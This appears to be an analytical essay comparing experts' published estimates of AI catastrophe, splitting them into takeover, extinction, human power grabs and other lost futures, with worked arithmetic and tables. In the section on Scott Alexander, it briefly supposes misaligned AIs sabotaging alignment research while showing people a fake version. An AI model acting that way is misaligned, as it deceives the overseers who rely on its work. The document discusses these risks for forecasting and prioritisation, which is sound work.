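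Some people who take both routes seriously don't give a separate probability for each. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a fast and a slow path to extinction. Its author is one of the researchers behind the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of its economy, politics and culture. The essay calls extinction possibly "more likely than not" but gives no separate figure for either path.

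### A much lower estimate

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is far more optimistic than Critch, but he also gives takeover less than half of his total. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He got there by multiplying five probabilities, each of which supposes that the earlier steps have already happened:

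| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| Near misses don't lead people to shut AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

He then gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future. Because "in other ways" excludes the 2.6%, his total is about 10.6%. He uses p(doom) for the 2.6% alone, which leaves out three quarters of that total. The 8% is also less informative, because he doesn't derive it from steps and it could consist mostly of engineered plagues or mostly of dictatorships.

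He doesn't think either figure covers the largest loss. He expects most of the lost value to come from futures that are merely much worse than they could have been. To see how that could be, suppose there is a 10.6% chance of losing everything, and that otherwise the future turns out 60% as good as possible. The disasters cost 10.6% of the value at stake, while the mediocre futures cost 0.894 × 40%, or about 36%. (The 60% is invented.)

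The forum post with the 17.42% figure makes the same distinction and leaves such futures out of its total. Its example is a country that grows by 2% a year and becomes rich, but falls further and further behind one that grows by 5%. Whether such a future counts as irreversibly bad depends on how much is lost. In the 60% example, humanity keeps more than half of what it could have had, so the future wouldn't qualify.

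### Alive, with the future ruined

Christiano didn't elaborate on the examples he gave for his 15% (people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments), but it isn't hard to imagine cases that, unlike a dictatorship, don't require anyone to want a bad result. Governments might commit AIs to enforcing a treaty forever before anyone understands what it gives away. Or people might rely on flattering AI advisers until hardly anyone can tell a good argument from a bad one.

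One reader was interested that Christiano rated the risk of "going crazy" roughly as high as the risk of takeover. The reader thought this risk would be a great opportunity if anything could be done about it, since so few people were working on it. Another replied that it would probably be considerably harder to influence because it would happen later, when civilisation already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. A third commenter gave figures similar to Christiano's but was more sceptical about ruin without takeover, because they considered the world so robust that derailing it would take "active effort".

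Humanity could also dwindle without a massacre. In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer jdp, who used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, replaces that figure with seven outcomes. The one he considers most likely combines long wars fought with cheap autonomous weapons and birth rates that never recover. In that scenario, states see less reason to invest in people as machine labour gets cheaper.

He compares this to the decline of American horses, whose number fell 75%, from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. The same drop would return the US human population to roughly its 1906 level, far from extinction. Most of such a fall could come from fewer births, so a forecaster might not count it as the death of most humans. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling birth rates out of their classification because they are concerned with people being killed.

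### People who seize power with AI

Dictatorships have usually ended because rulers died or lost the cooperation of people they depended on. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought recalled a military regime in Ghana that handed back power after much of society stopped cooperating. Rulers with sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people with machines.

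Davidson thinks AI makes it more plausible that an elected leader could dismantle the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader could deny opponents access to the best AI, and would no longer need officials who might refuse an order. He considers the armed forces the most extreme case. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, but current law might allow the government to program robot soldiers to obey the president. A coup could succeed even if only 10% of the robots secretly served the plotters, provided the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

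Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that one person could stage such a coup even in an established democracy. Davidson says in a forum post about that work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, that one person taking over the world might be worse than AIs doing so. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI takeover as the more pressing problem but says that power concentration would politically disempower almost everyone.

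Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a chief executive who uses AI to become dictator. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the piece, gave this a 2% to 20% probability if humanity avoids an AI takeover.

The 2% to 20% range assumes no takeover, so the overall probability is lower. With Christiano's 22% for takeover, it becomes 0.78 × 2% to 0.78 × 20%, or about 1.6% to 15.6%. The top of that range would be higher than Christiano's estimate for all ruined futures of this kind combined, even though it doesn't include presidents or generals.

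A LessWrong reader of Kastner's piece thought the danger was lower. The reader guessed that subtle manipulation, such as adjusting what people see on social media, couldn't multiply an executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than about ten. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 1% chance to about 9%. The reader thought the starting chance was small enough for success to remain unlikely, but had low confidence in the guess.

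Human and AI takeovers also affect each other's probability. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control them. Misaligned AIs could then take power for themselves. If so, some attempted coups would count toward the AI takeover estimate, and preventing coups would lower both estimates.

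### Futures worse than death

Three of Christiano's readers asked how bad his non-deadly futures would be. One asked how the probability was spread between something like *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and "maximally efficient torture". Another asked about dystopias that people couldn't escape even by killing themselves. The third asked for his probability of an s-risk, the usual term for a future with suffering on an enormous scale. The post doesn't divide its 15% by severity, so that figure could consist almost entirely of disappointing but bearable societies or include a few percentage points of something far worse than extinction.

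The last of the seven outcomes in jdp's essay is torture by AI. He gives probabilities for some of the others, such as under 1% for a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything into worthless objects. But he declines to analyse torture in any detail or give a probability for it, because he thinks that spreading ideas about it makes things worse.

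## Putting different people's breakdowns side by side

Jdp left one outcome without a number, and most people who publish a breakdown leave gaps. They also divide up the future differently. Critch estimates the probability that everyone is dead by 2050, Christiano estimates the probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, and Greenblatt estimates the probability that everyone dies if AIs have already taken over. To compare them, a reader has to convert their numbers to the same set of outcomes and accept that some entries will be missing.

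### A procedure

If extinction and AI takeover always count as losing the future, the four outcomes defined at the start can combine in only eight ways. A grid gives each of these a letter:

| Who dies | AI takeover | No takeover, future lost | No takeover, future not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity or fewer | A | D | G |
| More than half, with survivors | B | E | H |
| Everyone | C | F | |

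Takeover is A + B + C, extinction is C + F, and the total for irreversibly bad futures is the sum of A through F. The comparison takes four steps.

1. Enter each probability the person stated against the letters it covers, with its date, its deadline and any condition. Christiano's 11% for takeovers that kill most people, for example, covers B and C together.
2. Use the overlaps to set limits on what the person didn't state. Extinction can't be likelier than the death of most humans, and it can't be likelier than an irreversibly bad future.
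3. Leave everything else blank. A blank isn't a zero, since someone who never mentions dictatorship may still think it quite likely.
4. Divide extinction by the total to get the extinction share.

If the person gave only ranges or limits, the share has limits too:

lowest extinction / highest total ≤ extinction share ≤ highest extinction / lowest total

Critch gives 85% to extinction and 15% to survival, but he doesn't say how well the survivors live. His total for bad outcomes is therefore between 85% and 100%, and extinction's share of that total is also between 85% and 100%.

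### A forecast with a third left unclassified

One reply to Christiano's 2023 post, apparently by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, is harder to compare with the others. It gives 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for things being fine, and 33% for outcomes that fit none of these categories. The reply calls the 33% Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can put odds on.

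Ngo listed his inputs and results without the working in between, but it is easy to reconstruct. Setting aside the 33% leaves 67 percentage points. He gave a 10% chance to existentially bad misuse, such as people using AI to make weapons, which takes 6.7 of the 67 points and leaves 60.3. He then treated the future as a race between solving alignment and AIs taking over the world. He thought alignment was the easier of the two on balance, so he gave it a 60% chance of coming first:

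takeover = 0.40 × 60.3 = 24.1

fine = 0.60 × 60.3 = 36.2

doom = 24.1 + 6.7 = 30.8

These round to his published numbers. (Taking 10% of the full 100 points for misuse would have given 33% for doom, so he must have taken it from the 67.)

He pictured many people going on to live fairly reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so he put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. If the other half of takeovers kill everyone, they contribute 12 percentage points. Nearly half of the misuse disasters would also have to kill everyone for the chance to reach even 15%. Extinction makes up 48% to 65% of his 31% total (15/31 to 20/31).

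Ngo's unclassified third makes his total hard to compare with anyone else's. At 31%, he looks much less worried than Christiano, whose total is 46%, but Christiano had no such category, so his other figures include any futures he couldn't picture. If we assume that one of Ngo's named outcomes happens, we have to divide his figures by 0.67, which raises his total to about 46%, the same as Christiano's.

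That calculation assumes that the unclassified futures are bad about as often as the others. They might all be fine, or all be disasters:

| | As stated | Supposing a named outcome happens | Unclassified futures could be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 31% | 46% | 31–64% |
| Everyone dies | 15–20% | 22–30% | 15–53% |
| Extinction share | 48–65% | 48–65% | 23–83% |

The extinction share is the same in the first two columns because its numerator and denominator are both divided by 0.67. This makes the share safer to compare than the total, unless the unclassified futures are very different from the ones Ngo had in mind.

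*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a LessWrong post, advises people who give a number to mention that it would change under other views about Knightian uncertainty. Ngo listed the 33% separately, so his readers can work out the change. Someone who had spread it over the other categories without saying so would have published a total of 46% and looked about 50% more worried than Ngo.

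Ngo noticed that many of his figures were close to Christiano's. He guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative such explicit numbers are. Their estimates differ most for disasters without a takeover, where Ngo gave about 7 points and Christiano gave 24.

### Vitalik Buterin and a reader who objected

Buterin, the Ethereum founder, discussed his estimates in August 2025 on *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. According to a LessWrong reader who wrote about the episode, Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction therefore makes up at least 9/12, or 75%, of his p(doom). That leaves at most about 3 points for all other bad outcomes, including an AI takeover that spares people and extinction after 2050.

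The reader thought this was far too confident that doom, if it came, would come soon and kill everyone. The reader put doom at about 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, so extinction by 2050 made up about 17% of the reader's doom estimate. The reader pointed out that the same share for Christiano could be no higher than 43%.

Buterin and the reader nearly agree about the chance of extinction by 2050. They disagree about the other outcomes in their totals, to which Buterin gives 3 percentage points and the reader gives 50. Anyone who saw only the totals, 12% for Buterin and 60% for the reader, would take them for an optimist and a pessimist and might suppose that the reader thought extinction five times as likely.

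Both shares are lower limits, because an extinction in 2070 would count as doom but not as extinction by 2050. This makes little difference for Buterin, whose share can rise only from 75% to 100%, but the reader's could rise from 17% to almost any higher figure.

Buterin may also have meant something narrower by "doom". PauseAI's list describes his 12% as the probability of AI takeover. If that is right, the figure leaves out permanent human dictatorships, and his total for irreversibly bad futures could be well above 12% without him having changed his mind.

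The reader suspected that Buterin, on reflection, would raise his p(doom) and leave his extinction estimate about the same. To match the reader's figure of 17% for extinction's share of p(doom) this way, he would have to raise his p(doom) from 12% to 54%. If he kept it at 12%, he would have to cut his extinction estimate to 2%.

### Losing the cosmos and losing everyone

Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on LessWrong, puts the probability of extinction at 20–40%. He thinks humanity is much more likely to lose most of its "cosmic wealth", meaning the resources of the wider universe, but describes that probability only as "very high". If he meant 90%, extinction would account for 22–44% of that probability. Because he gives no number, the entry for his extinction share has to stay blank.

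Nesov was replying to someone who used "doom" to mean a universe filled with AIs that have no moral worth. He tested this definition by asking whether it would be doom if machines took the rest of the universe but left the Earth untouched and protected, or if aliens whose lives matter morally exterminated humanity and then lived happily among the stars. The other person thought such cases were hair-splitting and doubted that most people gave them much probability.

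For Nesov, though, something like the first case is central. If he gives 90% to losing the cosmos and at most 40% to extinction, at least half of his probability goes to futures where people survive with only a small part of what they could have had.

The procedure can fail in his second case, where the other person didn't much care about preserving humanity as it is now, so long as whatever came next shared some human values. Someone like that might not count every extinction as a loss, so dividing their probability of extinction by their p(doom) wouldn't give a share, and the result could exceed 100%.

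An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently by Matthew Barnett, could mislead in a different way, because the single-digit probability he gives covers only AIs suddenly taking over the world and then quickly killing everyone. His probability of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause is higher, though he doesn't state it, and he thinks it is higher still over very long periods.

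His "under 10%" covers only the fast part of outcome C. It leaves out slow takeovers that end in everyone's death and all extinctions without a takeover, so it is a lower limit on his probability of extinction. A list that gave only this number would make him look relaxed about extinction. One reader thought that even the gradual future he considered most likely could lose nearly all its value through subtle misalignment, without any sudden extinction.

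### An estimate from past events

Most of these people started from their own sense of how things might go. Zach Freitas-Groff looked for past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, known to forecasters as reference classes. His *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) measures how often such events wiped out a species, or how large a share of resources the newcomers ended up with. These are some of his weighted averages for a fifty-year period:

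| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% of other species die out | It takes 6% of resources |
| Alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Governments and companies | | They control 20% of resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% are transformative |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | They reach 30.5% of the economy |

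Depending on how he combined the classes, the average was about 0.03–4% for human extinction by 2070 and about 16–26% for the share of humanity's resources under AI control. He considered this gap the distinctive result of the exercise.

The 3.9% for inventions may look odd, since no invention has ever wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

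0.5 / (*n* + 1)

With 81 inventions this gives 0.61%, the lowest figure he reports for this class. With seven it gives a little over 6%, close to his highest. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one counts individual inventions or broad categories. It also depends on the 0.5, which he acknowledges comes from the starting assumption and not from history.

The figures for control can't go in the takeover column because most of them aren't probabilities. A 20% share of resources could mean a one-in-five chance that AIs control all resources, or a certainty that they control a fifth of them. Freitas-Groff also points out that AI control could in theory increase what humanity is able to achieve. He says only that the risk of an existential catastrophe should lie between his two ranges, which is too imprecise to give an extinction share.

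He offers this as a starting point that people should adjust, and the choice of classes is highly debatable. Readers who think the best comparison is what humans did to other animals should be more worried than his averages suggest. His results still fit Nesov's general view that people are much more likely to lose control of most resources than to die out.

### Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo

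Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a p(doom) of 20%, but other figures in the same post imply a much higher total. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He puts the chance that the first AIs past this point will want to at 20%. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The 30% applies to the remaining 80%, so the total is

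0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

At 44%, this is almost the same as Christiano's 46%. The p(doom) that Alexander gives people covers less than half of it.

His probability of extinction could be anywhere from 20% to 44%. The other 24 points include AIs that are partly misaligned and regimes with abhorrent values, but also nuclear war and plagues that kill everyone, and he doesn't give separate probabilities for these. His extinction share is therefore at least 45%.

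Alexander's 20% depends a good deal on who does the alignment research. He would say 50% if companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives made them. His estimate is lower partly because AIs no smarter than the best human researchers might solve alignment if companies ran millions of them, and such AIs might arrive before any that could defeat humanity. Misaligned AIs might deliberately fail at this research, but they would also want their successors to share their aims, so they would have to do good research in secret while showing people a fake version. He thinks people might plausibly catch them.

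He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. This hardly changes his p(doom), partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". He thinks a good pause could last 20 to 50 years. A pause that long would remove much of the risk of extinction by 2050 but leave the long-run risk nearly unchanged.

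Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic, but we can't separate his estimates by outcome. In April 2025 he put his p(doom) at 70–80%. According to the summary of his interview that September with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he expects the default path to end in AI takeover and human extinction, because AIs could pursue their goals better without people. He gave 25–30% odds to a better future, with verifiable international agreements and a democratic process for choosing the values of superintelligent AIs.

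The remaining 70–75% covers more than extinction, because the better future is a demanding one and the world could miss it without everyone dying. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, people survive after developers pause at the last minute and solve alignment, though Kokotajlo calls this a terrifying path that nobody should aim for. He also gave a 10–20% chance that AI progress reaches a long plateau, which might postpone either outcome.

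### An interactive map

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a website that makes some of these comparisons automatically, built by a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The site splits the future by threat pathway, meaning how the danger comes about. Users first estimate the probability that AI makes a catastrophe more likely. They then divide the worlds where it does by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. For a single AI, they also estimate whether it has any internal picture of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects the catastrophe or causes it by mistake. A simple missile-warning system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation, for example, would have no internal picture of the danger.

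People could use the map to make an outcome breakdown, though it isn't one itself. They can change the danger from "existential catastrophe" to "everyone dies" and set any time frame. Someone who filled in the tree once for each danger, with the same time frame, could divide the "everyone dies" result by the "existential catastrophe" result to get an extinction share. This would avoid the mismatched deadlines in Buterin's figures.

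The site can also compare two people's estimates and find the steps that contribute most to their disagreement. In one example, A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in worlds where the danger comes from several AIs, and B gives 15%. If A accepted B's figure, A's overall probability of catastrophe would rise by 2.2 percentage points. That implies A gives such worlds a probability of 44%, since 44% of 5 points is 2.2.

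Agreeing about one step can also push two people further apart, as Herrington notes. Buterin and the reader who objected to his figures are only one point apart on extinction by 2050, at 9% and 10%, because their differences over the total and over extinction's share of it nearly cancel out. If Buterin accepted the reader's extinction share but kept his own total, his estimate would fall to 2%. If he accepted the reader's total but kept his own share, it would rise to 45%.

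Some LessWrong readers thought the map included the wrong questions. One couldn't see why it mattered whether a superintelligence had a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how quickly AI would improve and whether governments would take the risk seriously. One of the developers replied that in any structure made for everyone, some parts will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The site also includes preset worldviews for prominent figures. An AI estimated these from public statements and the figures haven't endorsed them, so they can't substitute for those people's own estimates in a comparison.

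### The comparison

The table lists everyone's figures by date. It has no column for the overall probability that most humans die, because only Christiano gives one. "Total" is the probability of an irreversibly bad future, or the person's p(doom) where that is the closest available figure. The table includes an upper limit on the probability of extinction only where that limit is lower than the total.

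| Person | Date | AI takeover | Extinction | Total | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | 22% | at most 20% within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | at most 43% within the ten years |
| Ngo | 2023 | 24% | 15–20% | 31%, with 33% unclassified | 48–65% |
| Freitas-Groff | 2023 | | 0.03–4% by 2070 | | |
| Critch | 2024 | 35% or 85%, depending on the definition | 85% by 2050 | at least 85% | at least 85% |
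| Kokotajlo | 2025 | | | 70–80% | |
| Buterin | 2025 | | at least 9% by 2050 | about 12% | at least 75% |
| Reader who objected to Buterin | 2025 | | 10% by 2050 | about 60% | at least 17% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | | about 25% if AIs take over | | |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2025 | 2.6% | | about 10.6% | |
| Levin | 2026 | | at most 29% | | |
| Alexander | 2026 | | at least 20% | 44% | at least 45% |
| Nesov | unknown | | 20–40% | "very high" | |
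| Barnett | unknown | | at least a single-digit figure | | |

People whose total probabilities of disaster are fairly similar can differ several-fold on extinction. Critch's total is at least 85% and that of the reader who objected to Buterin is about 60%, but Critch puts extinction by 2050 at 85%, while the reader puts it at 10%. Nesov's total may be as high as Critch's, but his probability of extinction is a quarter to half of Critch's.

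People with very different totals can also agree about extinction, as Buterin and his critic do. Ranking people by total can even reverse their order by extinction risk. The critic's total is higher than Ngo's and Alexander's, but Ngo and Alexander both give extinction a higher probability than the critic's 10%, although neither set a 2050 deadline.

The missing figures make other comparisons uncertain. Alexander's and Christiano's totals are two points apart, but their probabilities of extinction could both be about 20%, or they could be 44% and 10%. Bentham's Bulldog and Buterin both have totals of 11–12%, but Bentham's Bulldog might give almost all of his total to extinction or almost none. Only six of the thirteen people gave enough figures to put any useful limit on their extinction share.

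## What the splits are good for, and how far to trust them

Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that, on typical worldviews, someone who raised their estimate of the chance of extinction given an AI takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't act very differently. Christiano similarly told a reader that it matters whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but not very much for his own priorities, because a world run by AIs that care little about humans already seems pretty bad for humans.

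### Why the split might not matter

The argument assumes that a takeover forfeits most of the future's value even if everyone survives. If a future under human control is worth 100, extinction 0, and a takeover with survivors 5, then a takeover with a 10% chance of killing everyone leaves 4.5 points on average, and preventing it gains 95.5. If the chance is 90%, preventing it gains 99.5, which is about 4% more, and hardly anyone would change jobs over that difference.

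The answer changes for someone who cares mainly about the eight billion people now alive. Preventing a takeover saves 800 million of them on average in the first case and 7.2 billion in the second. It also changes for someone who doubts that AI rule would be worthless. If a takeover with survivors is worth 80 points instead of 5, preventing one gains 28 points in the first case and 92 in the second.

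Many people may not see human disempowerment as doom. In a small online poll about AI doom, around 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count it. The organiser did, but thought that AIs in charge would probably help to end poverty and ageing. Most of the organiser's estimated risk of doom was of disempowerment without mass death, so they would call building human-level AI unacceptable only if the chance of doom reached about 80%. They still wanted a pause before superintelligence. Another participant, who expected powerless humans to end up dead, called such trade-offs monstrous and compared them to choosing what percentage of humanity to kill.

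Christiano's figures also give a different ranking of risks depending on what the reader cares about:

| Kind of bad future | Chance of losing the future | Chance that most people die within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Other failures that leave most people alive | 15% | 0% |
| War, terrorism and similar causes | 9% | 9% |

The other failures are second in one column and last in the other. Someone who goes by the last column also has good reason to ask how deadly takeovers are. If only 10% of them killed most people, the 11% would fall to 2.2%, and war and terrorism would be about four times as large a risk. At 90% it would rise to about 20%, more than twice the risk from war and terrorism. (The column counts only deaths, and a person who cares about the living would presumably also mind if they spent their lives in a dystopia.)

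### Preventing takeover or preventing deaths

Greenblatt mentions that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, such as a pandemic started by a rogue AI, without stopping a takeover in the long run. Suppose a funder can pay for either better monitoring of AIs or better defences against pandemics. The chance of a takeover is 20%, and a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Monitoring would lower the chance of a takeover to 18%. The defences wouldn't change the chance of a takeover, but would lower the chance that it kills everyone to 30%.

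| | Neither | Monitoring | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, everyone dies | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Takeover with survivors | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| No takeover | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 720 million | 480 million |
| Average value of the future, if a takeover with survivors is worth 5 | 80.5 | 82.45 | 80.7 |
| The same, if it is worth 50 | 85 | 86.5 | 87 |

A funder who counts lives should choose the defences, which save four times as many people. One who thinks AI rule is worth 5 points should choose monitoring, which gains almost ten times as much value. Let *v* be the value of a takeover with survivors. Then

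gain from monitoring = 2 − 0.01*v*

gain from defences = 0.04*v*

The two are equal when *v* is 40. Above that, the defences are better even for someone who cares only about the long-run future.

The example leaves out delay. If monitoring slowed AI down, and AI would have cured diseases, a funder who counts lives would also have to subtract the people who died waiting for the cures.

### The neglected 15%

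Christiano's readers disagreed about whether the other failures, to which he gives 15%, are a neglected opportunity or would come too late for people to influence much. His figures can't settle this, because the benefit of working on a risk is roughly its probability multiplied by the fraction of it that the work removes. He also gives 15% to takeover by AI that humans build, so the choice between the two depends on that fraction, which he doesn't estimate for either. The timing objection also seems weaker for some failures than for others. Governments could make unwise commitments fairly early, before AIs do most of the world's thinking, but Christiano doesn't say how much of the 15% comes from such commitments.

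People with very different estimates of takeover risk may disagree less than they expect about the value of work on other problems. One commenter compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If both think extra effort is equally effective, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person. But work on other problems is useful if there is no takeover, which the first person considers 40% likely and the second 99% likely. The first person should therefore still value that work about 0.4 times as much as the second does.

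Yudkowsky's complaint that p(doom) should depend on what people do also applies to breakdowns. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* said the probabilities they found valuable were mostly for a bad outcome given particular facts about misalignment and a particular safety strategy. Christiano's estimates for takeover, 15% with realistic efforts and 50% without them, are a rough example, but he gave no such pair for the other failures.

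### Do the numbers carry any information?

Christiano's estimate swings between 33% and 66% from day to day, a fourfold difference in odds. Ngo thought the similarity between his figures and Christiano's mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are, and said he seldom works them out because he doesn't find them very useful. Christiano replied that his own numbers added little beyond quantifying his basic stance, and Ngo agreed. The two had probably read many of the same arguments, so their similar figures aren't strong confirmation of each other.

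Others object to giving such estimates at all. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't confident in it and thought that routinely asking people for quick estimates makes the estimates seem more important than they are. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls forecasts of extinction from AI highly misleading.

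The fullest recent criticism of these estimates is Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The essay asks readers to imagine cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Most people would start to doubt the cardiologists. It also argues that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong, since a forecaster who survives can always point to the other 70%. The writer would prefer that researchers make testable claims, for example about whether models that pass safety tests behave differently when conditions change.

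A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another, even though it can't refute a 30% forecast. Suppose two people give 95% and 50% for an AI takeover within three years, and none happens. The first gave that result a 5% chance and the second gave it 50%, so it favours the second by ten to one. This works only if the forecast names an outcome people can recognise and a date by which it should happen, which rules out an undated p(doom).

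Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). He calls *C* the Belief in a catastrophe and *C* + *I* its Plausibility, which covers everything the evidence doesn't rule out. The ordinary probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*).

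| Forecaster | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Both would report 25%, though the second has almost no evidence either way. Ngo's figures nearly fit this format, with 31% for doom, 36% for things being fine and 33% unclassified. Treating the 33% as ignorance gives a probability of 46% and a Plausibility of 64%, as in the earlier comparison. But Ngo meant the 33% to cover futures that match none of his categories, which isn't quite the same as missing evidence.

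Lohn admits that his numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice at estimating them. Different rules for combining several experts' answers can also give quite different results. His simplest suggestion is to ask experts two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. These questions would work for each line of a breakdown as well as for its total.

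Even a very rough number may help start a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking people at AI companies for their estimates. An answer below 1% suggests they don't know the arguments, while 80% means the conversation can move on to what they should do. A podcast host who regularly asks guests the same question thinks it may yield only about one bit of useful information, namely whether the guest's estimate is between 10% and 90%.

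### If every figure could be wrong by half

Suppose each figure in a breakdown could be wrong by half in either direction, so that a stated 10% might mean anything from 5% to 15%. A larger figure *a* is then sure to stay above a smaller figure *b* only if

0.5*a* > 1.5*b*

so *a* has to be more than three times *b*.

| Comparison | Figures | Ratio | Does the order survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: Ngo and Christiano | 24% and 22% | 1.1 | No |
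| Christiano: other failures and mass death without takeover | 15% and 9% | 1.7 | No |
| Christiano: takeover and mass death without takeover | 22% and 9% | 2.4 | No |
| Bentham's Bulldog: people's use of AI and misaligned AI | 8% and 2.6% | 3.1 | Just |
| Takeover: Christiano and Bentham's Bulldog | 22% and 2.6% | 8.5 | Yes |
| Extinction by 2050: Critch and Buterin's critic | 85% and 10% | 8.5 | Yes |

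Christiano's four exclusive bad outcomes are too close in probability to rank, because the largest (15%) is less than twice the smallest (9%). Rounding his estimates to the nearest 10% makes takeover and mass death equally likely, at 20% each, and splits mass death equally between takeover and other causes.

His broader view holds up better. Mass death makes up 20 of his 46 points. If that 20 and the remaining 26 could each be wrong by half, its share would be between about 20% and 70%. Extinction is a form of mass death, so its share within the ten years could be at most about 70%. The same errors would leave Vera, the invented forecaster, with an extinction share of at least 75%. Christiano would therefore still put a larger share of his total on outcomes with survivors than she does.

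This is a harsh test because it allows one estimate to be too high while another is too low. If Christiano feels gloomier on some days and raises his estimate for every bad outcome by half, their order and shares stay the same. He didn't say whether his estimates tend to rise and fall together.

### Checking a view against itself

A commenter under the post about Yudkowsky defended numerical estimates because they let people check whether several beliefs are consistent. Christiano's readers did this when they noticed that his figures for takeover and for deaths had different time limits. He also had to explain why he used the same 9% for mass death and for extinction. Both problems were visible only because he published more than the 46%, and they didn't depend on whether the right number was 9% or 13%.

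Another commenter replied that a number only summarizes someone's thinking, and that readers can learn very little from it about the reasoning behind it. The Cosmos Institute essay adds that consistent beliefs can still be false. Both points are right, but an inconsistent breakdown must contain at least one mistake, and finding it is useful.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports plenty of inconsistency among 96 people in Spain who forecast what well-known people would do. One question, in April 2019, was whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants gave a direct probability, then estimated her chance of winning and the lowest chance at which she would take the risk. Anyone who put her chance of winning above that threshold should also have put the probability of an election above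 50%. Nearly 64% of participants broke this rule on at least one of three questions.

Most then left their direct forecasts unchanged when they had the chance to revise them. The forecasts that people changed became more accurate on average.

### Whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate

Gomez and colleagues also calculated new forecasts from the parts, using four formulas. Three did better than the direct forecasts. The fourth did worse because it turned nearly every pair of estimates into 0% or 100%. Even with the better formulas, around half of the forecasts scored worse than simply answering 50%, and some of the improvement came from pulling ill-informed guesses towards 50%.

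Older research is mostly about estimating quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a number by multiplying its parts. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. A later review of 16 studies found an improvement in all of them, and an average error reduction of 35% in the eight that measured it.

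AI forecasters may also benefit from splitting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI models answer 500 questions about events in late 2025, with and without first researching three to five sub-questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with sub-questions. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though the split forecasts scored better in 94% of the random resamplings. The split forecasts also drew on additional research, some of it two days newer, so splitting may not account for all of the improvement.

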